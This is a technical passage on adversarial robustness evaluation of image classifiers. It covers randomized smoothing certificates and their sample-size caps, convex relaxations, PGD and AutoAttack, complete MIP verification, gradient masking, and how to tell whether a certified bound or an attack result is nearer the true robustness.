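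The value of α limits how often the procedure returns an invalid radius, here to at most one run in 1,000. It is not the probability that a particular radius is invalid, since a given radius is either valid or not. The limit accounts for sampling error but not for rounding errors in the software.

### Sample size caps the radius

If all n samples agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n). This is always below 1, so no certificate can exceed

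$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

The table gives this cap for α = 0.001, along with the radius when 99 per cent of the samples agree.

| Samples | Radius if all agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.83σ | 1.60σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.31σ |

If the true vote share is 99 per cent, unlimited samples would certify a radius of 2.33σ. The certified radius falls short of that by less than 2 per cent with 100,000 samples and by about 31 per cent with 200. The shortfall can be much larger when the votes are unanimous. A base classifier that gives the same class everywhere has an infinite r*, but 100,000 samples certify only 3.81σ.

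In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy with σ = 0.5 was 29 per cent at a radius of 1.5 but fell to zero at 2.0 because the cap is 1.91. The zero is therefore not evidence that the classifier is weak at 2.0. If an attack left 25 per cent of images unbroken at that radius, the sampling budget alone would guarantee a 25-point gap between the two estimates. The cap can also help identify reporting errors. The paper's summary table lists 19 per cent for σ = 0.5 at a radius of 2.0, which is impossible with 100,000 samples. The appendix gives that figure for σ = 1.0.

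Taking more samples raises the cap only slowly. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds with 100,000 samples, so a million would take about 18 minutes and raise the cap by only 14 per cent. Increasing the noise level σ raises the cap proportionally but produces a different classifier. Going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1.0 lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 37 to 33 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered images from 57 to 44 per cent. A curve that uses the best σ at each radius therefore combines several classifiers, and perhaps none of them achieves every value on it.

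### Gaps that more samples cannot close

Cohen and colleagues call their guarantee tight in the sense that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because some base classifier with the same shares would fail just beyond R. The actual base classifier may be far more robust once smoothed, so a tight guarantee doesn't imply that R is close to r*.

They prove this with a classifier that takes a single number as input. In one version, σ is 1 and the base classifier answers B for inputs between −0.613 and 0.613 and A for all others. At an input of 0, the noise lands outside the interval 54 per cent of the time, so the smoothed classifier answers A. It answers A everywhere else too, because noise centred on any other point lands inside the interval less often. Its r* is therefore infinite, but the certified radius at 0 is only 0.1, even with the exact vote share.

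Another loss comes from a simplification in the formula. The full theorem uses the vote shares of both the winner and the runner-up:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The usual procedure assumes that all the votes the winner did not get went to one rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A. Cohen and colleagues found that this was usually close to the truth. But if the winner has 60 per cent of the votes and the runner-up only 10, the full formula gives a certified radius of 0.77σ and the simplified one gives 0.25σ.

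Using the full formula requires bounds on several vote shares at once, and each bound may fail. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, argue that some earlier work divided α between only two classes, which makes the stated confidence too high. The safe method, a Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues instead use the initial samples to sort the classes into groups, typically three to five, and divide α by the number of groups. With 10,000 samples and unanimous votes, dividing α by five instead of 1,000 raises the largest possible radius from 2.99σ to 3.14σ.

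### The base network is a different classifier

An attack on the base network gives an upper bound on the base network's r*, which may be larger or smaller than the smoothed classifier's. In the one-number example, the two classifiers disagree at 0, and a change of 0.613 alters the base classifier's answer, but no change alters the smoothed classifier's. Conversely, a base network may classify an image correctly and withstand every change up to 0.3, yet misclassify most noisy copies of the image. With σ = 0.25, the noise moves a 784-pixel image by an l2 distance of about 7, far beyond the region where the base network is known to be right.

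Attacking the smoothed classifier itself is harder because each step has to take the noise into account. Cohen and colleagues used 20 gradient steps and averaged the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each step, so one attack took 20,000 gradient computations. Their attack raised the average loss, a measure of how wrong the base network's outputs are. They point out that the attacker has a slightly different goal, which is to give another class more votes than the correct one. A failed attack of this kind is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the upper bound from a successful one may be loose.

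Confirming that an attack worked also takes sampling, because nobody can compute the output of the smoothed classifier g exactly. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure classifies a batch of noisy copies of the input, returns the leading class if its lead is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. It returns a class other than g's true output with probability at most α, so the attack's upper bound has its own failure probability.

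Abstentions need separate treatment because an evaluation that counts them as successful attacks may report an upper bound below a valid certificate. An attacker can bring the vote close to a tie with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, and the procedure will then often abstain. The certificate still holds, because it covers the answer of g and not the procedure's ability to identify it. Even without an attack, the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images when it used 100 samples and on 1 per cent when it used 10,000.

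Delattre and colleagues tried to explain why networks withstand attacks better than smoothing certificates suggest. The standard certificate allows for base classifiers whose outputs change abruptly. If the base network's outputs change slowly as the input changes, the vote share also changes more slowly, which justifies a larger radius. They tested this on LiResNet, a CIFAR-10 network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, using σ = 0.12 and 10,000 noise samples. They plotted certified accuracy with and without an adjustment for the network's Lipschitz constant, along with accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack. The adjustment brings the certified curve closer to the attack curve.

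The adjusted curve is an approximation, as Delattre and colleagues say, and not a lower bound. It relies on a search for the steepest slope near the image, which may miss steeper places, and on a correction calculated only at the image instead of over its whole neighbourhood. On this network, the slope estimate could probably be replaced by a guaranteed limit that isn't much larger. For the version trained with the most noise, the search gave a Lipschitz constant of 4.8, while multiplying the constants of the layers gives a guaranteed limit of 6. For ResNet-110, a conventional network trained with the same noise, the search gave 19 and the guaranteed limit was 9.7 billion.

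Delattre and colleagues write that the attack curve should ideally have come from attacking the smoothed classifier directly. They expect the reported accuracy under attack to be slightly too high because they consider the smoothed classifier harder to attack. But a classifier that is harder to attack would normally have higher accuracy under attack, not lower. The experiment shows that smoothness could account for part of the gap, but not how much. Sample size must account for some of it too, because with 10,000 samples and σ = 0.12 the standard certificate can't exceed about 0.38.

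### How failures add up

A failure rate of one in 1,000 applies to each input separately. Over 500 images, the expected number of invalid certificates is at most 0.5, but the chance of at least one can be as high as 39 per cent. Over CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the expected number can be as high as 10.

The chance that some certificates are invalid has little effect on certified accuracy, because a few invalid certificates barely change the percentage. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that turns the observed percentage into a lower bound with its own confidence level. For their ImageNet result of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5, based on 500 images, the corrected figure is about 48 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. They describe the difference as negligible and report the uncorrected figures.

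One invalid certificate can distort an average radius more, since its radius can be too large by any amount up to the cap. To make all 500 certificates valid together with 99.9 per cent confidence, the evaluator can divide α by 500 before running the procedure. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ, so there is little reason not to do it.

The same rule applies to a single certificate that depends on more than one estimate. Zhang and Frank, for instance, estimate both the variance of a regression model's output and the size of its gradient, and give each estimate half of the total failure probability. The rule also applies to repeated runs. If someone certifies an image ten times at α = 0.001 and keeps the largest radius, that radius has a failure probability of up to 1 per cent.

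### Estimating the share of harmful changes

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) measures robustness as the probability that a random change to the input makes the network fail. The user chooses the distribution of changes, such as a uniform distribution over all changes up to a given size. The failure probability is zero if no change is harmful, but it can also be zero if a few isolated changes are.

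The simplest estimate comes from drawing random changes and counting failures. If a million independent draws produce none, the harmful share is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3\times10^{-6}$$

at 95 per cent confidence. This is the same bound that limits a smoothing certificate when all votes agree, with α = 0.05. Smoothing converts the bound into a distance by using a theorem about Gaussian noise and a different classifier. For the original network, no such conversion exists.

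A linear boundary shows how little a small harmful share reveals about r*. Take an image with 784 pixels and all changes up to an l2 distance of 1, and suppose a flat decision boundary passes 0.5 from the image. Then r* is exactly 0.5, and every harmful change lies in the part of the ball beyond the boundary. The boundary cuts the ball in a disc of radius √(1 − 0.5²) = √3/2, and every point beyond it lies within √3/2 of the disc's centre. The harmful region therefore fits inside a smaller ball of that radius, and its share of the original volume is at most

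$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)^{784} = 0.75^{392} \approx 10^{-49}$$

A million random draws have less than one chance in 10⁴² of finding a harmful change. A gradient attack would find one immediately, because the gradient of a linear classifier points directly at the boundary. Zero failures in a million draws rules out only distances below about 0.16 for a linear boundary, and rules out no distance for a curved one, since a narrow spike of harmful changes could reach almost to the image.

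Smoothing does much better in this example, although it also uses random samples. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear two-class classifier leaves its answers unchanged, and that the certificate equals the true distance if the vote share is known exactly. With σ = 0.25, about 97.7 per cent of noisy copies fall on the correct side of the boundary, and 100,000 samples certify a radius of about 0.49. Uniform draws from the ball almost never cross the boundary, but the smoothing noise is large enough to cross it often, and the worst-case argument converts the frequency of crossings into a distance.

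Webb and colleagues estimate very small shares with multi-level splitting, which approaches the failures in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random changes and score each by how close it brings the network to failure.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores, and use the lowest of those scores as a threshold.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
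4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the point of failure, then multiply together the fractions kept in each round.

If the estimate falls below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, the method stops and returns zero. In the linear example, the method could reach the boundary in about 50 rounds because the score rises steadily toward the boundary.

Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed 8 of the 172. Multi-level splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. It typically took three seconds per property, compared with about three minutes for plain sampling.

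But its estimates have no guaranteed confidence level. The method can miss a small pocket of failures if the scores around it don't lead the samples there. Cohen and colleagues chose not to use it for their vote shares because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees. Plain sampling can't measure such small shares, but its limit of three in a million holds for every network.

### Using these results with L and U

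A smoothing certificate can serve as L for the smoothed classifier if U comes from an attack on the same classifier and both are l2 distances. The probability that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, even if the errors are related. If the certificate and the test that confirmed the attack may each fail with probability 0.001, the interval from L to U contains r* with at least 99.8 per cent confidence. The test should use fresh noise samples, since a search that tries many changes is likely to find some that succeeded only by chance.

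A limit on the share of harmful changes can't serve as L at any confidence level, so it needs to be reported separately. But if random sampling finds a harmful change, the size of that change is a valid U, and for an ordinary network it needs no confidence level. This U is usually loose in high dimensions, because almost all uniform draws from a ball lie close to its surface. Testing smaller changes in the same direction often gives a lower U.

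The share of test images on which sampling finds no failure is likewise an upper bound on the share that are robust. Webb and colleagues used this bound for 50 MNIST images, alongside a lower bound from certificates. They write that the upper bound can be made arbitrarily tight by lowering the threshold below which the method returns zero. But they also acknowledge that harmful changes may have zero probability, which suggests a limit, because no amount of sampling would be expected to find such changes.

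"Robust with probability 99 per cent" may mean that a network is robust on 99 per cent of inputs, rather than to 99 per cent of the possible changes to an input. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) defines a network as probabilistically robust if it is robust with at least a chosen probability over the distribution of inputs. A network that meets this definition at 99 per cent could still be vulnerable to small changes on one input in a hundred.

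### When nobody is attacking

Average-case measures can be more useful than r* when errors arise by chance. Mangal and colleagues argue that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks, whose inputs come from the world rather than an opponent. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. Some small changes to its input will almost certainly cause errors, and proving otherwise would be infeasible for a network that large. To decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, the manufacturer needs to know how often the network will fail.

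The two kinds of measure can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose network A has an r* of 0.1, but only one in 100 million random changes of up to 0.5 is harmful. Network B has an r* of 0.3, but one in 1,000 such changes is harmful. B is better against an attacker who can make changes of up to 0.2, because only A can fail. Under random changes of up to 0.5, B fails 100,000 times as often as A.

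A failure probability also gives information after a counterexample is found, when the network is already known not to be robust at that radius. Webb and colleagues tracked it while training an MNIST network to resist l-infinity changes of up to 0.1. The typical failure probability for changes of up to 0.2 fell during training, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. The certification method they compared it with ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

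The estimated failure probability depends on the chosen distribution of changes. Uniform noise changes every pixel independently, while rain, glare or a dirty lens changes many neighbouring pixels together, so a network with a tiny failure probability under uniform noise may fail often in bad weather. Webb and colleagues also accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more against an effective adversary. Even if only a 10⁻⁴⁹ share of possible changes is harmful, that offers no protection against an attacker who can follow the gradient to one instead of drawing changes at random.

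## Finding out which side of a gap is loose

A gap between a certified bound and an attack result doesn't show which is further from the true robustness. Finding out usually takes more computation, and it helps to know first how each method loses accuracy.

### How a proof loses accuracy

Relaxations lose accuracy at unstable ReLUs, units whose input can be either positive or negative within the allowed changes. Suppose the input y to such a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Fast-Lin, a fast method that Weng and colleagues proposed, encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines:

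$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y \;\le\; \text{relu}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l)$$

A network with one input x and two ReLUs shows the cost. Let its margin be

$$g(x) = 1 - \text{relu}(x) + \text{relu}(-x)$$

and let the original input be x = 0. Since relu(x) − relu(−x) = x, the margin is simply 1 − x. It reaches zero at x = 1, so r* = 1. For changes up to ε, both ReLUs receive inputs between −ε and ε, and all the lines have slope ½. A lower bound on g needs the upper line for relu(x), which has a minus sign, and the lower line for relu(−x):

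$$g(x) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{x+\varepsilon}{2} - \frac{x}{2} \;=\; 1 - x - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

The worst case is x = ε, where the bound is 1 − 3ε/2. This is positive only if ε is below 2/3, so Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 2/3, but the true radius is 1.

The certified bound is loose because the lower line lets relu(−x) fall to −ε/2, although a ReLU's output is never negative. Any lower line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 is also valid and gives a certified radius of 1/(1 + a). This radius ranges from 1/2 at a slope of 1 to the exact value, 1, at a slope of 0. CROWN chooses the slope separately for each unit, and α-CROWN searches for the best one.

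The triangle relaxation uses both extreme lower lines together with Fast-Lin's upper line. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter. The triangle relaxation is exact in this example, but it can still be loose when several units interact. For example, two identical units cancel in the margin 1 − 2relu(x) + 2relu(x), so the margin is always 1 and r* is infinite. The relaxation treats the units separately, and at x = 0 it allows the first unit's output to be ε/2 while the second's is 0. The bound is then 1 − ε, which certifies a radius of only 1.

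Looseness also builds up with depth. The bounds on each layer's inputs come from the relaxed layers before it, and wider input bounds make the next relaxation looser.

### How an attack loses accuracy

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common attack at a fixed radius. It starts at a random point in the allowed region around the input and repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the network's loss. If a step leaves the region, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed point. It can get stuck where no small step increases the loss, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the region.

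*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) explains that PGD finds an adversarial example only if it starts in that example's basin of attraction, the region from which its steps lead to the example. If such basins fill a share q of the allowed region, k independent random starts all miss with probability (1 − q)^k. Twenty starts all miss 12 per cent of the time when q is 10 per cent, and 98 per cent of the time when q is 0.1 per cent.

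Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD's success rate with exact values of r* on four MNIST networks. PGD nearly always succeeded when r* was small, but its success rate fell sharply as r* approached the allowed radius. They warn that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it to have many adversarial examples just inside the radius. Images that an attack can break only at a slightly larger radius are therefore good candidates for a longer attack at the original radius.

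Masked gradients cause a different kind of failure, because the attack's steps no longer point towards an adversarial example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of defence that cause it:

- Some defences shatter gradients by including a step that isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable, like Goodfellow's staircase.
- Others randomise the network or its input, so that the gradient changes from one evaluation to the next.
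- A third kind feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times, which can make gradients vanish or explode.

Running the same attack for longer often does little against any of them.

### Strengthening the cheaper side first

The first test is to strengthen whichever method takes less compute to rerun. An attack can take more steps, start from more points or use a different loss, and a verifier can use a tighter relaxation. If the estimate changes, the original was off by at least the difference.

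If the figure doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the stronger version may share the original's weakness. Salman and colleagues showed this for proofs by computing the best bound possible when a network is relaxed one layer at a time, as many fast verifiers do. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

One of their MNIST networks was adversarially trained and had two layers of 100 neurons. At an l-infinity radius of 0.1, a fast relaxation certified 28.7 per cent of test images, the best layer-wise relaxation certified 38.4 per cent, and 84.1 per cent withstood PGD. A complete verifier given an hour per image certified 65.6 per cent, so even the best relaxation was at least 27 points too low. The best relaxation took much more computation than the fast one and closed less than a fifth of the gap, but this did not mean that the rest of the gap came from a weak attack.

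The same study compared certified radii with the distances at which PGD found adversarial examples, using ten images per network. On normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the PGD distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained with the relaxation and between 1.5 and 2 for every CIFAR-10 network. These ratios don't show how much of the gap each method caused.

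Changing the type of method is therefore more informative than running a stronger version of the same one. For an attack, this could mean trying a gradient-free search, and for a proof, it means moving from a relaxation to a complete verifier.

### Running a complete verifier

Mixed-integer programming solves optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output y, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

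$$y \ge z,\qquad y \ge 0,\qquad y \le z - l(1-a),\qquad y \le u\,a$$

These constraints force y to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal z when a is 1. Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again. The solver starts from that relaxation. If the resulting bound is inconclusive, the solver fixes one of the binary variables at 0 and then at 1, and bounds each case separately. It drops a case once the bound proves it safe, and keeps splitting the others. Verifiers such as β-CROWN also use this method, called branch and bound. In the two-ReLU example, splitting on the sign of x makes both cases linear and gives the exact answer.

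Only unstable units need splitting, so the total number of neurons predicts running time poorly. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained with a relaxation had an average of 121 unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The adversarially trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds.

Running the verifier once, at radius (L + U)/2, is enough to find out whether L or U is nearer to r* for a single input. A proof at that radius means r* is above the midpoint, so U is nearer. A counterexample means L is at least as near.

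Running a complete verifier on a random sample of the undecided inputs is often enough to estimate robust accuracy. In the running example, Model A had a certified accuracy of 41.0 per cent, an accuracy under attack of 52.0 per cent, and 110 undecided inputs. Suppose the verifier checks 50 of these, chosen at random, and proves 40 robust and finds counterexamples for the other 10. If the same 80 per cent holds for all 110, then 88 are robust, and adding them to the 410 already certified gives a robust accuracy of about 49.8 per cent.

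The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95 per cent interval of 66 to 90 per cent for the robust share of the undecided inputs. That is 73 to 99 inputs, so robust accuracy is between about 48.3 and 50.9 per cent. This range is slightly wider than necessary because it does not account for the sample already covering nearly half of the undecided inputs. Correcting for that narrows it to about 48.7 to 50.6 per cent.

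The whole interval lies above 46.5 per cent, the midpoint between the original certified and attack figures, so the attack figure is closer to the true robust accuracy. The attack figure is about 2 points too high, and the certified figure is about 9 points too low. The conclusion that the attack figure is closer depends on the sample being random, because the 50 results alone prove only that robust accuracy is between 45.0 and 51.0 per cent. Proving another 16 inputs robust would establish it without that assumption.

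A much smaller sample might not have settled the question. If the verifier had run on ten inputs and proved eight robust, the estimate would still be 49.8 per cent, but the interval would be about 45.9 to 51.7 per cent, which includes the midpoint.

### When the solver runs out of time

Complete verifiers often reach their time limit on some inputs, and leaving those inputs out can bias the result. Suppose the verifier proves 22 of the 50 sampled inputs robust, finds counterexamples for 8 and times out on 20. Leaving out the time-outs gives a robust share of 22/30, or 73 per cent, and a robust accuracy of 49.1 per cent. But the true share for the sample could be anywhere from 44 per cent, if none of the 20 is robust, to 84 per cent, if all of them are, which puts the estimate of robust accuracy between 45.8 and 50.2 per cent. Even before adding sampling error, this range includes 46.5, the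 midpoint between the certified bound and the attack result, so the test no longer shows which of the two is nearer the true robust accuracy.

Results from Tjeng and colleagues show how large the bias can be. They verified one MNIST network with several solvers. The commercial solver Gurobi decided every image, giving a robust accuracy of 95.62 per cent, while the free solver GLPK timed out on 3.8 per cent of the images. Comparing the two results shows that 23 per cent of the images on which GLPK timed out were not robust, against only 1.7 per cent of the correctly classified images that it decided.

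Leaving out GLPK's time-outs would have given a robust accuracy of 96.4 per cent, which is impossible because PGD had left only 95.9 per cent unbroken. GLPK also found fewer counterexamples than PGD, so it makes sense to run a good attack before a complete verifier with a time limit.

The bias also affects average distances. Carlini and colleagues ran Reluplex on 90 combinations of image and target class for one normally trained network, and it finished on 38. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack's average l-infinity distance was 0.042 on those 38 and 0.063 on all 90, which implies an average of about 0.078 on the 52 unfinished ones. If r* followed the same pattern, its average over the finished cases would be far below its average over all 90.

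A safer approach is to count every time-out first as robust and then as not robust, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the unfinished inputs need more time or a different verifier. On one MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the solver timed out on 16 per cent of images, so robust accuracy could be anywhere between 69.2 and 85.6 per cent. An older semidefinite-programming verifier had certified 372 of the timed-out images, which raises the lower end to 72.9 per cent. The midpoint between that verifier's certified accuracy and the accuracy under PGD was 76.9 per cent, which is still inside the range, so we don't know which of the two is nearer the true robust accuracy.

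### What exact results show

For some networks, the solver decided every test image, which makes it possible to measure the errors of both the attack and the proof. Tjeng and colleagues did this for five MNIST networks. The table compares exact robust accuracy with PGD's figure and with the best certified figure from earlier work:

| Training | l-infinity radius | Unbroken by PGD | Exact | Certified earlier |
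|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% |
| Relaxation | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| Relaxation | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| Relaxation | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

PGD was closer to the true value than the certified bound in every row, but its advantage shrank as the radius grew. For the relaxation-trained networks, PGD's error made up 16 per cent of the gap between the two estimates at radius 0.1 and 42 per cent at 0.4, where its estimate was almost 10 points too high. Each radius had its own network, so differences between the networks may explain part of the trend.

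Salman and colleagues' results show that the answer can also depend on which proof is used. They trained four MNIST networks with a relaxation, and the solver decided every image:

| l-infinity radius | Unbroken by PGD | Exact | Best layer-wise relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |
| 0.2 | 66.15% | 63.67% | 62.50% | 58.33% |
| 0.3 | 42.71% | 40.15% | 39.83% | 33.15% |
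| 0.4 | 18.15% | 16.83% | 16.38% | 12.11% |

PGD was closer to the true value than the fast relaxation on all four networks. But the best layer-wise relaxation was closer than PGD on three of them, and at a radius of 0.3 its bound was only 0.3 points too low. So certified bounds aren't always looser than attack results, even on small networks.

The solver did not finish on the normally and adversarially trained networks, but its partial results were sometimes enough to tell which estimate was nearer to the true robust accuracy. For the adversarially trained network discussed earlier, the midpoint between the best layer-wise relaxation and PGD was 61.3 per cent. The solver had certified 65.6 per cent, so PGD was nearer regardless of the time-outs. For a normally trained network at a radius of 0.05, the solver could only place robust accuracy between 6.0 and 46.6 per cent. That range included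 the midpoint of 24.3 per cent, so either estimate could have been nearer.

Carlini and colleagues compared the CW attack's distances with the exact minimum distances on a network with 72 hidden neurons and on an adversarially trained version of it. In l-infinity, the attack's distances were on average within about 12 per cent of the exact minimum on both networks, counting only the cases that Reluplex finished. In many cases, though, the exact distance was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's. When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too.

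In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled on one farther away. The attack found the nearest example when it started a small step towards it, but taking random steps first didn't help much. Extra random starts would therefore have been a poor test of whether these distances were too large.

### Defences that fell to better attacks

Exact results like these come from ordinary networks whose gradients were informative enough for the attacks to work. Attacks have overestimated robustness by much more on defences that mask gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without proofs from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed to get around the masking defeated them.

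In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with thirteen newer defences and defeated them all. The defences' inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. A gap on a network with an unusual defence could therefore come mostly from the attack, even though the attack estimate was usually closer to the true value in the exact results.

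Several warning signs suggest that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack that can't see the gradients does better than one that can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.

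In each case, the attack does worse than it should, given its information or freedom. An attack with no size limit, for example, could replace the image with one from another class. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls the second sign a strong indication of masking. It adds that a defence can combine masking with a real improvement, in which case attacks that don't use gradients have some success but don't break the defence completely.

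The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat a checklist of five such signs as a sufficient test. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the checklist misses some cases of masking.

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) modify the defended network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the allowed changes, then run the attack on it. If the attack finds nothing, its failure on the original network is poor evidence of robustness. They applied the test to thirteen defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and the original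 evaluations of eleven failed it. Passing shows only that the attack can solve the modified problem, which may be easier than the original.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the risk of a single failure by combining four attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. One of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are all multiplied by a constant, because such scaling can make the usual loss so flat that its gradients round to zero. The third is the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth uses no gradients.

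Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 points. AutoAttack is a good default for the attack side of a gap, but it isn't tailored to any particular defence, so it can miss adversarial examples that an adaptive attack would find.

AttackBench (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) helps with choosing an attack. It compares more than 100 attack implementations under the same limit on network evaluations. Only a few consistently did better than the rest, and some of the others had programming problems that kept them from finding better solutions. AttackBench scores each attack's optimality against the best result from any tested attack, so if all the tested attacks share a weakness, an attack can score highly while its result is still far from r*.

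### Networks trained for certification

Gaps are now very small on some networks trained to be easy to certify. Melis and colleagues reported certified accuracy alongside accuracy under AutoAttack in 2026. Their CIFAR-10 results, discussed earlier, had gaps of about 1 to 3 points. The results on their other data sets, including TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, were:

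| Data set | l-infinity radius | Certified | Unbroken by AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 |

When the gap is 0.02 points, it hardly matters which estimate is closer to the true robust accuracy. It can matter more on TinyImageNet, where a network trained with the rival method CC-DIST had a certified accuracy of 23.57 per cent and an accuracy under attack of 32.66 per cent, a gap of about 9 points under the same verifier and attack. Running a complete verifier for longer on a random sample of the images it left undecided would show how much of the gap comes from the time limit.

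The adversarially trained teachers are much harder to diagnose. As with the teacher discussed earlier, the verifier certified none of the first ten images for any of them. Even if those ten had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with the verifier certifying up to 26 per cent of all images within its time limit. AutoAttack left 42 per cent of images unbroken for the CIFAR-10 teacher at a radius of 8/255. The ten failures provide almost no evidence about whether that figure is too high, because the verifier may have run out of time on robust images.

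On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, however, the student's certified accuracy (93.98 per cent) is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack (93.83 per cent). If both figures cover the same images, they prove that the student is more robust, even though nobody knows the teacher's exact robust accuracy.

### Why small networks may be a poor guide

Exact results are available only for networks on which a complete verifier can finish, and these networks are unrepresentative. Many were trained with a relaxation, which leaves them with few unstable units. Having few unstable units makes relaxations tighter and complete verification faster. On ordinary networks, the size of the gap may therefore differ, as may the shares of it due to the certified bound and the attack.

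Both kinds of error can also grow as networks and images get larger. Relaxations can lose accuracy at every layer, so deeper networks tend to have looser bounds. Attacks on larger images must search many more dimensions, and the starting points that lead to an adversarial example may fill a smaller share of the allowed region. Neither error grows at a known rate, so errors measured on a small network can't be extrapolated to a larger one.

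Carlini and colleagues justify small-scale tests by arguing that a defence that fails on a large data set is also likely to fail on a small one. If so, exact verification of a small version can expose a bad defence with less computation. But a defence could work on handwritten digits and fail on photographs, and they acknowledge that their positive result for adversarial training doesn't guarantee that it works at a larger scale.

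Even nearly complete verification can fail to show whether an attack result or a certified bound is more accurate. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified was a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained with a relaxation. At a radius of 8/255, the solver timed out on only 0.31 per cent of images and placed robust accuracy between 22.40 and 22.71 per cent. PGD gave 23.48 per cent and the earlier certified bound was 21.48 per cent, so each was off by about 1 percentage point. Their midpoint, 22.48 per cent, falls inside the solver's range, so either could be nearer to the true value.

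## Settling a contradiction between a proof and a counterexample

A proof and a counterexample contradict each other when a verifier has certified an input up to some radius but the network misclassifies an altered input within that radius. The counterexample is much easier to check, because the certificate covers infinitely many inputs and depends on a large program being correct. A valid counterexample refutes the certificate, at least for the software and hardware on which the network failed, though a failed attack would not confirm it.

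This section concerns claimed proofs. A CLEVER score above an attack's distance means the score is wrong, but CLEVER scores are estimates and were never guaranteed. An average L above an average U may only mean that the averages cover different inputs.

### The order of work

The cheapest checks come first:

1. Confirm that both claims concern the same network file, preprocessing, input, radius and property.
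2. Run the network on the altered input again, allowing no tolerance on the input or the output.
3. Measure how far the input lies past the decision boundary.
4. Repeat the calculation in higher precision.
5. Look for a bug in the verifier.

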